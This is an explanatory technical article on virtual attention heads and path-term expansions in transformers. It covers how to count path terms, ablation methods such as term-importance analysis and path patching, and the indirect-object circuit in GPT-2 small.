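# Path terms and virtual attention heads in deep transformers

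## What path terms are and how fast they multiply

A path term is one term in a sum that describes a transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, produces a score called a logit for every token that could come next. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Under some simplifying assumptions, the logits are exactly the sum of the path terms, one for each route that information can take from input to output through a sequence of heads. A route through two or more heads behaves much like an additional head with no weights of its own, and is usually called a virtual attention head.

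*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "virtual attention head". The paper came from the AI company Anthropic and is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Elhage and colleagues found virtual heads fairly unimportant in a two-layer model and speculated that they matter much more in larger ones. The speculation is tempting because a model with twelve layers of twelve heads has about 23 trillion virtual heads.

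### The parts of the model

A transformer has a vector at each token position called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which comes from an embedding matrix $W_E$. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so a late layer receives the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector into logits. In the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained, the stream typically had 768 dimensions and each layer had 12 heads.

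What a head moves is separate from where it moves it. The attention pattern $A$ covers the where. It is a square matrix with a row for each destination position and a column for each source position, and the entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. No weight is negative, each row sums to one, and positions later in the text get zero. The OV matrix $W_{OV}$ covers the what: it is the linear map from the vector at the source to the vector that the head writes at the destination. The head's output at position $i$ is therefore

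$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

A shorter notation is $(A \otimes W_{OV})\,x$, where the left matrix mixes positions and the right matrix acts on the vector at each position. The pattern $A$ comes from a QK matrix $W_{QK}$. The head scores each pair of positions by $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one.

In these models, $W_{OV}$ is a 768 × 768 matrix, but the vector passes through only 64 dimensions between input and output. A head can therefore read from only a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream and write only to another 64-dimensional subspace.

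Real transformers alternate attention layers with MLP layers, small feed-forward networks that act on each position separately. An MLP applies a nonlinear function, so its output for the sum of two inputs is not the sum of its outputs for each, and the computation can't be divided into separate paths at that layer. Elhage and colleagues therefore studied attention-only models. They acknowledge that leaving out MLPs is a drastic step, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

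They also left out bias terms, which is harmless, and layer normalization, which matters more. Layer normalization rescales the stream before each layer takes its input. Most of the operation can be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices, leaving only division by a single number that varies with the text, the position and the layer. The expansion still holds, because this number only reweights the paths that go through that layer. But paths through different sets of layers are scaled by different factors, and Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes their sizes hard to compare. This makes it hard to rank virtual heads in a real model.

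### Multiplying out the layers

Suppose one runs the model on a text, records every attention pattern and holds the patterns fixed. Softmax was the only nonlinear step left, so with frozen attention patterns each layer is a linear map, namely the identity (the stream passing by unchanged) plus the sum of the layer's heads. The whole model is a product of such maps, with later layers on the left:

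$$T = W_U \cdot \prod_{l=L}^{1} \Big( \mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h \in H_l} A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h \Big) \cdot W_E$$

Here $H_l$ is the set of heads in layer $l$, and $W_U$ and $W_E$ act at each position alone. The rest is school algebra. Just as $(1+a)(1+b) = 1 + a + b + ab$, two layers multiply out to

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+ \sum_{h \in H_1 \cup H_2} A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big) \;+ \sum_{\substack{h_1 \in H_1 \\ h_2 \in H_2}} \big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big)$$

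The order of a path is the number of heads it passes through. The opening term is the direct path, which has order zero. It moves no information between positions, so it can only predict the next token from the current one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". The middle terms have order one and pass through a single head in either layer. For example, that head can attend from "in" back to an earlier "keep" and raise the logit for "mind". The terms in the last sum have order two and are the virtual heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same expansion for one head per layer, which has four terms, and calls the single-head terms "full OV circuits".

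The expansion is exact apart from layer normalization. For the text that produced the attention patterns, the path terms add up to the attention-only model's logits.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) had already derived this expansion in *Attention is not all you need*, and Elhage and colleagues credit them with it. Dong and colleagues used it to prove that a stack of attention layers with no residual stream and no MLPs drives the vectors at all positions towards one another extremely fast as depth grows. Without the residual stream, every path must pass through a head in every layer. To include the stream, they treat it as an extra head in each layer, numbered zero, with the identity matrix as both its pattern and its weights. A path is then a list of heads, one per layer, which is also the easiest way to count paths.

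### Why only V-composition yields a new head

A later head takes its input from a stream that already contains the outputs of earlier heads. It can use an earlier output in three ways, which *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) briefly defines. In Q-composition, the earlier output passes through the later head's query weights and changes what that head attends to from a given position. In K-composition, it passes through the key weights and changes how well each source position matches a query. In V-composition, it passes through the value weights and becomes part of the content that the later head moves.

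V-composition is the case in which two heads merge into something of the same kind. Feed the output of head $h_1$ into the values of head $h_2$, and the result at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A^{h_2}_{ij}\, W_{OV}^{h_2} \Big( \sum_k A^{h_1}_{jk}\, W_{OV}^{h_1}\, x_k \Big) = \sum_k \big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big)_{ik}\; W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}\, x_k .$$

The right-hand side has the same form as a single head's output, with the product of the two patterns as its attention pattern and the product of the two OV matrices as its OV matrix. The product of the patterns is a valid attention pattern because multiplying matrices with non-negative entries and rows that sum to one gives another matrix with the same properties. Longer chains work the same way, and each additional head adds one factor to each product.

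Q- and K-composition do not reduce like this. Write the stream as $e + o$, the embedding plus an earlier head's output. The later head's score for positions $i$ and $j$ then splits into four parts:

$$e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + o_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^T W_{QK}\, o_j + o_i^T W_{QK}\, o_j$$

The part with $o$ only on the left is Q-composition, the part with $o$ only on the right is K-composition, and the part with $o$ on both sides involves both. The scores are a sum of parts before softmax, but the attention weights after softmax can't be divided into a share for each part. So the earlier head changes where the later one attends, but the pair has no separate attention pattern of its own.

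*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) adds Q- and K-composition to the path expansion as separate terms. Two layers then give ten terms before splitting by head: three without composition, three with one composition and four with several. Taylor notes that this version is not strictly true because of the nonlinearities. The path expansion without these added terms avoids the problem by taking the computed attention patterns as given.

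A path's order counts only the V-links in its chain, so it leaves out Q- and K-composition, whose effects are inside the attention patterns. The standard example of K-composition is an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "The quick brown fox" and later "the quick brown". An early head has written some information about the previous token into each position, so the stream at "fox" records that "brown" came before it. When the induction head processes the second "brown", it finds a match at "fox" and copies "fox" forward. The induction head needs the early head to find that match, but the path that carries "fox" to the output goes through the induction head alone and therefore has order one. Elhage and colleagues note the same limitation in their two-layer result, which rules out V-composition as important in that model but doesn't address Q- or K-composition.

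### A worked example: two tokens back

Many models contain previous-token heads, whose pattern puts nearly all the weight on the position just before the current one. On four tokens the ideal version is the matrix on the left below, with rows as destinations. The first token has nothing before it and must attend to itself. Two such heads in successive layers form a virtual head whose pattern is the product:

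$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the result, token four attends to token two and token three attends to token one. Neither head looks two tokens back, but the pair does. (The second token stops at the first, where the text begins.)

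Real attention patterns are less sharp, and multiplying them spreads the weight over more tokens, so long chains become diffuse quickly. If each of two heads puts 0.8 of its weight on the previous token and 0.2 on the current one, the virtual head at token four puts 0.64 on token two, 0.32 on token three and 0.04 on token four.

What the virtual head moves also depends on the product $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$. If the later head reads from dimensions of the stream that the earlier head doesn't write to, this product is close to zero, and the virtual head moves almost nothing even though its pattern attends two tokens back.

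### Counting the terms

In a transformer with $L$ layers of $H$ heads each, a path of order $k$ goes through one head in each of $k$ layers and skips the other layers. There are $\binom{L}{k}$ ways to choose the layers and $H^k$ ways to choose the heads, so there are $\binom{L}{k} H^k$ paths of order $k$, the formula that Dong and colleagues state. The total number of paths is $(H+1)^L$, since a path can go through any of the $H$ heads in each layer or skip the layer.

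Two layers of 12 heads give $1 + 24 + 144 = 169$ terms, and 144 of them are already virtual heads. For twelve layers of 12 heads the numbers are of another kind altogether:

| Order of path | Number of terms | Share of all terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct path) | 1 | negligible |
| 1 (single heads) | 144 | negligible |
| 2 | 9,504 | negligible |
| 3 to 9 | about 1.4 × 10¹² | 6% |
| 10 | about 4.1 × 10¹² | 18% |
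| 11 | about 8.9 × 10¹² | 38% |
| 12 | about 8.9 × 10¹² | 38% |
| All | about 2.3 × 10¹³ | 100% |

About 77% of the terms pass through 11 or 12 heads. A path drawn at random has only a one in thirteen chance of skipping a given layer, so on average it goes through about eleven of the twelve. With more heads per layer, long paths make up a larger share of the terms. Dong and colleagues plotted these distributions for several well-known architectures and singled out GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, as the most extreme case.

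The number of path terms of any fixed order grows only polynomially with depth. The number of single heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, the number of two-head chains roughly with its square, and the number of three-head chains roughly with its cube. The total across all orders grows exponentially, because each new layer of 12 heads multiplies it by 13.

### What the count leaves open

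All 23 trillion terms come from the same 144 heads. With the dimensions given above, the OV matrices of those heads contain about 14 million weights, so the terms outnumber the weights by more than a million to one. Each head appears in a thirteenth of all terms, about 1.8 trillion, and changing its weights changes all of those terms, so training cannot adjust one virtual head without also changing others that contain the same heads. For this reason, Dong and colleagues, who describe a deep attention network as an ensemble of shallow ones, add that the members of the ensemble are interdependent.

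The number of terms also doesn't determine their combined size. In a simplified model where every head only multiplies its input by 0.01, the 144 single-head terms sum to 1.44 times the direct path. The 9,504 two-head terms sum to 0.95 times the direct path, though each is only one ten-thousandth of its size. The terms of order 11 and 12, which make up over three quarters of all terms, sum to less than a billionth. If each head instead has a random sign, the terms partly cancel, and the single-head terms typically sum to about 0.12 and the two-head terms to about 0.01. The number of terms is the same, but the contribution of virtual heads relative to single heads is about eight times smaller.

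Taylor points out that such an expansion helps only if a fairly small number of terms, preferably of low order, accounts for most of the model's output. One reason to hope for this is that narrow heads in a wide stream can use separate dimensions and so avoid interacting. But the heads of one layer together usually have about as many dimensions as the stream, so, as Taylor also notes, a fair number must interact with heads in the previous layer unless their outputs are small.

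Elhage and colleagues guessed that virtual heads matter in larger models partly because of what such heads could do, not only because of their number. A single attention pattern can already be fairly abstract, such as attending to the start of the current clause or to the subject of the sentence, and a chain could combine these two into "attend to the subject of the previous clause". They also often saw heads that attend one token back but did not often see heads that attend two back, and suggested that virtual heads may already provide whatever is useful about attending two back. This observation is weak support, because the same paper mentions two-layer models with a head that attends somewhat further back than the previous token, and the lack of one kind of head is at best indirect evidence that something else does its job.

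They also argue that an ordinary head is too large for some small tasks, because it has a single attention pattern and dozens of dimensions to fill. Whether a text is in the first, second or third person, or in the past or present tense, is very little information, and using a whole head to move it would be wasteful. Virtual heads are plentiful and add no parameters, so a deep model might use them for such tasks. I would give this argument the most weight, with one reservation.

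The saving is real only if the products of two existing heads' attention patterns and OV matrices happen to suit the task, or if training can adapt both heads to the task without harming what each does on its own.

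## Measuring the joint effect of paths of each length

The usual way to test whether part of a language model matters is ablation, which means switching that part off and measuring how much the loss rises. The loss is the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. Virtual heads are hard to ablate because no activation in the network belongs to a particular virtual head, so there is nothing to set to zero. Testing them one at a time could also mislead, since thousands of terms that are each negligible may matter together. Elhage and colleagues were concerned about this second problem in their two-layer model, and they devised a procedure called term-importance analysis that ablates all paths above a chosen order at once.

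### The term-importance algorithm

The procedure runs the model several times on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and record every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the patterns frozen. Each head computes its output as usual. Save that output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Record the loss. Call this run 0.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. At each head, add the output saved in the previous run, and save the newly computed output for the next run. Record the loss. This is run 1.
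4. Repeat step 3 for run 2, run 3 and so on. The fall in loss from run $k-1$ to run $k$ is the marginal effect of the paths of order $k$.

In run 0 every head receives the bare embedding, so the saved outputs are single-head terms. Run 1 adds them to the stream. A head in a later layer now receives the embedding plus the single-head outputs of earlier layers, and what it saves includes paths of order two. In symbols, let $x_l^{(k)}$ be the stream entering layer $l$ in run $k$, and $s_h^{(k)}$ the output that head $h$ in layer $l$ saves. Then

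$$x_l^{(k)} = x_0 + \sum_{h' \text{ in layers before } l} s_{h'}^{(k-1)}, \qquad s_h^{(k)} = (A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h)\, x_l^{(k)},$$

with all saved outputs equal to zero before run 0. If the stream in run $k-1$ contains exactly the paths of order $k-1$ or less, each saved output contains those paths extended by one head, and the stream in run $k$ contains exactly the paths of order $k$ or less.

For example, suppose a model's residual stream is a single number. The embedding is 1, the head in layer 1 multiplies its input by 0.5, and the head in layer 2 multiplies its input by 0.4.

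| Run | Head 1 receives | Head 1 saves | Head 2 receives | Head 2 saves | Final stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.1 |

The last value is the normal output, 1.5 × 1.4. The step from 1.9 to 2.1 is the virtual head, 0.5 × 0.4.

No path can be longer than the number of layers, so run $L$ always reproduces the normal output, and its loss is already known. A model with $L$ layers therefore needs $L+1$ passes, including the one that records the patterns. A model with twelve layers of twelve heads has 23 trillion terms but needs only 13 passes. The method also uses modest memory, because the outputs of the heads in a layer add up and it is enough to save one vector per layer and position.

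In their two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found that the order-two terms had only a small marginal effect on the loss. They concluded that anyone studying such a model should concentrate on the direct path and the single heads. When they divided the single-head terms by layer, they found that the second-layer heads were the ones worth studying. Those include the induction heads, whose whole benefit counts as order one because the frozen attention patterns already include the first-layer head's contribution. For the same reason, the measurement doesn't count virtual heads that affect where a later head attends.

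### Short paths get the credit first

Marginal loss also depends on the order in which terms are added. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and the order-one terms and the order-two terms each raise the correct token's logit by 3 relative to the other. The loss is 0.69 with neither group, 0.05 with the order-one terms, and 0.002 with both. The order-one terms are therefore credited with fourteen times as much of the reduction in loss as the order-two terms, even though both groups change the logits equally. If the order-two terms were added first, they would get the larger share instead.

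Term-importance analysis adds short paths first, so it favours them over long paths wherever both push towards the same token. Correcting for this takes little extra compute. In an attention-only model, logits add up exactly, unlike losses, so subtracting run 1's logits from run 2's gives the sum of all order-two terms. One can then subtract that sum from the full model's logits and measure how much the loss rises. A small effect both when adding these terms to the shorter paths and when removing them from the full model would be much better evidence that virtual heads are unimportant than a small effect in only one of the two tests.

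### Testing long paths on their own

Dong and colleagues ran a different test on slightly deeper models. They trained small six-layer transformers on three tasks: memorizing random binary labels for the tokens of 500 English sentences, sorting eight letters alphabetically, and deciding which of ten points in a plane lie on their convex hull (the outline a rubber band would make around them). The models had two heads per layer for the first two tasks and three for the third. After normal training, they drew random sets of paths in which every path had the same length, added up only those paths' outputs, normalized the sum and measured how often it gave the right label.

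Paths of length one scored above 0.8 on memorization, 0.6 on sorting and 0.65 on the convex hull. Longer paths did little better than guessing, although the gap between them and length-one paths was smaller on the convex hull. Length-zero paths contained no useful information. Dong and colleagues concluded that the transformer relies almost exclusively on short paths.

That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. A six-layer model with two heads per layer has 12 paths of order one and 240 of order four. A random sample of ten covers most of the order-one paths but about 4% of the order-four paths, so if only three or four of the longer paths were useful, most samples would miss them. Dong and colleagues varied the sample size, but a larger sample also adds more useless paths along with any useful ones. Normalizing the sum discards its size, which is part of what one wants to know. A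 long path may also be useful only for correcting what short paths contribute, and it would then look useless when tested alone.

The rank-collapse theorem mentioned earlier gave a theoretical reason to expect the result. It bounds how far the vectors at different positions are from being identical in a network with neither a residual stream nor MLPs. After each attention layer, this distance is at most the cube of its previous value, times a constant. If the constant is 1 and the distance starts at 0.5, it falls to at most 0.125, then 0.002, then less than a hundred-millionth. The cubing arises because the attention patterns become more uniform as the vectors become more alike, and so mix them more thoroughly.

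A path inside a normal transformer lacks that loop. Its patterns come from a residual stream that has not collapsed, so the only averaging left comes from multiplying the patterns together, which Dong and colleagues describe as much slower. Some patterns hardly average at all. For example, a chain of sharp previous-token heads just reaches further back. For networks with a residual stream, Dong and colleagues prove only that some choices of weights avoid collapse, and they call their upper bound too loose to be informative.

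Even a fully collapsed path could be useful. It delivers the same vector to every position, which doesn't help with sorting letters but is enough to carry a fact about the whole text, such as whether it is written in the past tense. Elhage and colleagues thought virtual heads might suit small tasks of this kind. All three of Dong and colleagues' tasks need a separate answer for each position, so they are close to a worst case for long paths.

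Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues (2024) give a clear example of a path that fails alone but helps when combined with other paths, in *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory*. They analysed a simplified transformer whose output is a sum over paths, and derived how training weights each pair of paths. In their theory, a finite-width network learns to strengthen useful combinations and suppress harmful ones, which improves its performance on new examples. An infinitely wide network can't do this and weights all paths equally.

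One of their experiments used a network with two layers of two heads each, which gives four paths, to classify noisy sequences. They designed one path to solve the task, and it reached about 94% accuracy alone. The other three each performed at chance, about 50%. Two of these made the network worse when combined with the good path, but the third made it more robust to noise. Dong and colleagues' test would have rated all three equally useless.

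However, it is unclear from the theory whether long paths matter, because the model has no residual stream and therefore no short paths to compare them with. The model also has no MLPs, and it computes every attention pattern directly from the input.

### What goes wrong in a deep model

Term-importance analysis would need only 49 passes on a model with 48 layers, but a search in December 2026 found no published run of it on a deep language model. There are several obstacles to running it, some easier to remove than others.

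Layer normalization is the easiest problem to fix. In run 0 the stream holds only the embedding, so recomputing the divisor would rescale the stream differently than in the normal run. Dong and colleagues write normalization as an input-dependent rescaling of the weights, which suggests recording the normal run's divisors along with its attention patterns and freezing both. The terms then add up correctly again, though a small total for one order may still partly reflect large divisors.

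Cancellation is harder to deal with. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads clear space in the residual stream by reading what earlier layers wrote and writing its negative. A path through an ordinary head and then one of these erasing heads is a large virtual head that only removes a single-head term. Run 1 would leave the unwanted material in place, so the big improvement in run 2 would be attributed to virtual heads. In a deep model, the intermediate runs could produce outputs far from the normal one. Suppose each of twelve layers has one head that adds −0.5 times the stream to the stream. The normal output is about 0.0002 times the input, but runs 0 to 4 give 1, −5, 11.5, −16 and 14.9 times the input. The loss in those runs would be a poor measure of what the model does with its virtual heads.

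MLPs are the most serious obstacle, and each way of handling them has a drawback. One can replay the MLP outputs recorded on the normal run, treating them as additional embeddings. The expansion is then exact, but even run 0 contains everything the MLPs computed from earlier heads, and the order of a path counts only the heads since the last MLP. One can instead let the MLPs recompute on the reduced stream, but then they receive inputs unlike any from training, and their outputs can't be separated by path order. Or one can replace each MLP with its derivative, the linear map from a small change in its input to the resulting change in its output.

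With derivatives the algebra works again. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) writes the derivative of the whole model as a product with one factor per layer,

$$J = \prod_{l} (I + J_l) = I + \sum_l J_l + \text{products of two or more},$$

where the single terms correspond to one attention step between tokens and the products to routes with several steps. The accompanying argument assumes that the longer routes spread their attention fairly evenly over the text. A sharp virtual head, such as "two tokens back", would violate exactly that assumption. A derivative also answers a narrower question than term-importance analysis does, since it concerns the effect of a small change and not the origin of the whole output.

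### Grouping paths by the kind of layer

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (Shu, 2026) uses derivatives to sort paths into four families. Bypass paths go straight down the residual stream, attention-only paths go through one or more attention layers, MLP-only paths go through one or more MLPs, and mixed paths go through both. Subtraction can separate these families. Blocking all the MLPs leaves the bypass and attention-only paths, and blocking all the attention layers leaves the bypass and MLP-only paths. Subtracting the contributions of these three families from the full derivative leaves that of the mixed paths.

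Shu injected a small change into the middle of a network and calculated how much each family contributed to the resulting change in the output. If the contributions are $t_1, \dots, t_4$, the measure of interference is

$$R = \frac{(t_1 + t_2 + t_3 + t_4)^2}{t_1^2 + t_2^2 + t_3^2 + t_4^2}.$$

$R$ averages 1 when the contributions have random signs. A value below 1 means the families cancel, and a value above 1 means they reinforce each other. In ViT-B/16, a transformer image classifier, $R$ was 0.28 for changes derived from background textures. It was 1.11 in Swin-T, another image transformer, so cancellation isn't a general property of the architecture.

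For language, Shu tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on prompts about pairs of named people and their attributes, with 256 pairs for each model. Both models showed net cancellation. The attention-only and mixed families opposed each other, and their interaction lowered $R$ by 0.26 in Qwen and 0.33 in Llama. The bypass and MLP-only families also opposed each other, and their interaction lowered $R$ by 0.21 in Qwen and 0.11 in Llama.

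Cancellation between groups of paths occurs in real language models, so a small net effect doesn't imply small terms. But the measurements don't isolate virtual heads, because the attention-only family combines paths through one head with paths through many, and the full derivative includes changes to the attention patterns as well as to the content that heads move. The grouping also affects how much cancellation is measured. When Shu divided the last MLP's units into two groups without changing anything else, the extra cancellation for the tested relation, compared with random changes, grew from 0.03 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.05 to 0.17 in Llama, because opposite contributions had been cancelling within one family. Order-one and order-two paths could easily be cancelling within the attention-only family in the same way.

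### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

A virtual head requires a later layer to depend on what an earlier layer wrote. Researchers can look for that dependence without expanding any paths, and there are two lines of evidence about it.

The first is the size of the residual stream. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) found that the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model. The length grew similarly in several other models but fell in some from the research group EleutherAI. Since layer normalization divides by the length, a vector written early makes up a shrinking share of what later layers receive. After 30 layers of 4.5% growth, that share has fallen to about a quarter of its original value. Turner speculated that this might make layers read mostly from the layers just before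 them and so remove exponentially many virtual heads.

I don't think the growth supports that conclusion by itself. Heimersheim and Turner also found that the heads' OV matrices grow at about the same rate as the stream. A later head therefore divides an early vector by a larger number but also multiplies it by larger weights. As a result, the chain through both heads keeps about the same absolute size however far apart they are, but its share of the later head's output shrinks.

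The growth could even be a sign of long paths. Suppose the residual stream is a single number and each of 36 layers adds 4.5% of its input. The stream then grows from 1 to 4.9. The direct path contributes 1, single-layer paths contribute 1.6, and paths through two or more layers contribute the remaining 2.3, or 46%. This figure is not an estimate for GPT2-XL, because real layers write in many directions and much of the growth comes from MLPs. But if layers do read mainly from their recent predecessors, information from the input must pass through many layers to have much influence at the end. This pattern would remove paths with wide gaps between layers and make paths through nearby layers more important.

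The second line of evidence comes from Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), who skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the output of each later layer changed, mostly on ten school mathematics problems. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, they report that these outputs changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but little when it was in the second half. The second-half layers were just as important for the model's prediction, but they seem to adjust the answer largely independently of one another.

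In a variant of the experiment that bears more directly on virtual heads, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had barely any effect, except for a few layers at the very top. In a virtual head that moves information in two steps, the first head writes to an intermediate position and the second head reads from it. If heads in later layers read almost nothing that second-half layers write at earlier positions, few such two-step chains can start in that half.

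The evidence is less informative about the first half of the network. Skipping a layer there disturbs MLPs and attention patterns as well as the content that heads move, so a large effect doesn't establish V-composition. Csordás and colleagues also removed a layer's contribution from the input of one later layer at a time, without letting the change spread, and found scattered pairs of layers that build directly on each other, some of them far apart. They compare these pairs to induction heads, which would make them examples of K-composition, but they are also reasonable places to look for virtual heads. Many virtual heads are possible, since even six layers of twelve heads have 4.8 million paths.

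Deeper models don't seem to use a greater proportion of their layers. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared Qwen-2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that the proportion of layers doing effective work stayed about the same across model sizes and didn't rise for harder tasks. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes, from a comparison with small trained models, that language models use most of their layers much like an ensemble. Each layer makes a similar contribution with a different error, and adding the contributions averages the errors out. If so, extra layers mostly add more short paths.

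These results weaken the guess that virtual heads become more important with scale, but they don't rule it out. Even at a constant proportion, the number of effective layers grows with the total number of layers, and Hu and colleagues did find more effective layers in the larger models. The number of possible chains among those layers grows faster still, even if the rest of the model only refines the answer.

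## Confirming that a particular chain of heads does work

Measuring all virtual heads together doesn't show which of them, if any, a model uses for a given task. To confirm that one chain matters, researchers change the information passed along it and check whether the model's answer changes. The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 heads in each layer.

### Path patching

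Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a technique called path patching. It needs an original prompt and an altered one that lacks the information of interest. To test whether an early head affects the values of a later head:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again, but replace the early head's output with the one from the altered prompt and hold the other heads at their original outputs. Record the value vectors that the later head now computes.
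3. Run the original prompt once more with those value vectors in the later head. Let everything after it recompute, and measure how much the answer changes.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 prevents the earlier head from affecting the later head through them. Since step 3 replaces only the later head's values, that head attends exactly where it did before, and any change comes from V-composition. Recording and replacing its queries or keys instead of its values tests Q- or K-composition.

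The MLPs between the two heads recompute in step 2, so the measured effect includes changes in their outputs caused by the early head. A virtual head in the strict sense excludes those changes, and freezing the MLPs too could isolate it. The choice of altered prompt also limits the test. If a path carries the same information in both prompts, patching it changes nothing, however useful that information is.

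### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to the IOI task, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their altered prompts used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. This difference averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of examples.

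Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Three "name-mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero) attend from the final position to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name into the prediction. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 affect the name movers' queries, which is Q-composition. Patching those paths made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues called the four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

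The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. But their output also contains the position of the first "John", which they don't attend to directly, so some earlier head must have written that position at the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four such heads. Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two are induction heads, which attend to the word just after the first "John".

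Each of these pairs forms a virtual head, because the earlier head feeds into the S-inhibition head's values (V-composition). For a duplicate-token head, the combined pattern runs from the final position through the second "John" to the first. If the duplicate-token head put all its weight on the first "John", the virtual head would put about half its weight there.

The chain mostly carries the position of a name rather than the name itself. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with altered position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect. A position is a small piece of information, the kind that Elhage and colleagues thought virtual heads might be good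 at moving.

The evidence for the chain comes from interventions and attention patterns. Wang and colleagues did not check whether the duplicate-token heads' OV matrices copy positional information, or work out how the induction heads produce a position signal. Their paper therefore shows that the V-link works but does not explain the virtual head's OV matrix.

Other heads can also compensate for the ones that are knocked out, which is why knocking out all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Later heads recompute in step 3 of path patching, so the same compensation can hide a path's importance. A large effect is therefore good evidence that a chain matters, but a small effect is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

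The complete circuit of 26 heads reproduces 87% of the logit difference, but it isn't a full account either. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the original logit difference.

### Checking the links one branch at a time

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) examines the same circuit without patching. Its method needs only a single ordinary run. It starts at a chosen head and divides credit for that head's output among earlier components, keeping the query, key and value branches separate. The paper applies this method to 100 IOI prompts and ranks the earlier heads within each branch.

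| Link | Branch | Median rank of best-placed head | Share of cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition to name mover | Query | 1 | 100% |
| Duplicate-token to S-inhibition | Value | 1 | 95% |
| Induction to S-inhibition | Value | 2 | 96% |
| Previous-token to induction | Key | 3 | 98% |

"Found" means that a head of the expected type was among the 100 components with the most credit. This threshold is generous, but the ranking still discriminates, since previous-token heads appeared in the value branch of S-inhibition heads in only 21% of cases, with a median rank of 10.

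The ranks in the table exclude heads in layer 0. Two duplicate-token heads in that layer rank near the top almost everywhere, but they also do so when no name is repeated, so their high ranks are little evidence of a role specific to this task.

Chen and colleagues also removed the repeated name from the prompts. The share of the S-inhibition heads' credit that went to one duplicate-token head, summed over all three branches, fell from 4.4% to 0.2%. For one induction head, it fell from 3.0% to 0.3%. Several layer-0 heads had shares of roughly 7% to 15% both with and without the repetition. The links that Wang and colleagues described therefore depend on the repetition, but they account for a small part of the input to the S-inhibition heads.

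For IOI, Chen and colleagues removed a name from the prompt but didn't cut any connection in the model. Their knockout experiments used a different family of models, Pythia, on ordinary text. The method also gives the three branches equal weight, so the ranks compare heads within a branch and can't show that values matter more than keys. The causal evidence for the V-link still comes from path patching.

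### Virtual heads that act through attention patterns

Term-importance analysis freezes the attention patterns, so it doesn't count virtual heads that affect where a later head attends. The IOI circuit suggests that this omission can be large, although this is a deduction from the definitions, not an experimental result.

The virtual head formed by a duplicate-token head and an S-inhibition head matters mainly because the name movers' queries read the position it writes, so the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John". If an ablation deletes everything the virtual head wrote but keeps the attention patterns frozen, the name movers will still attend to "Mary".

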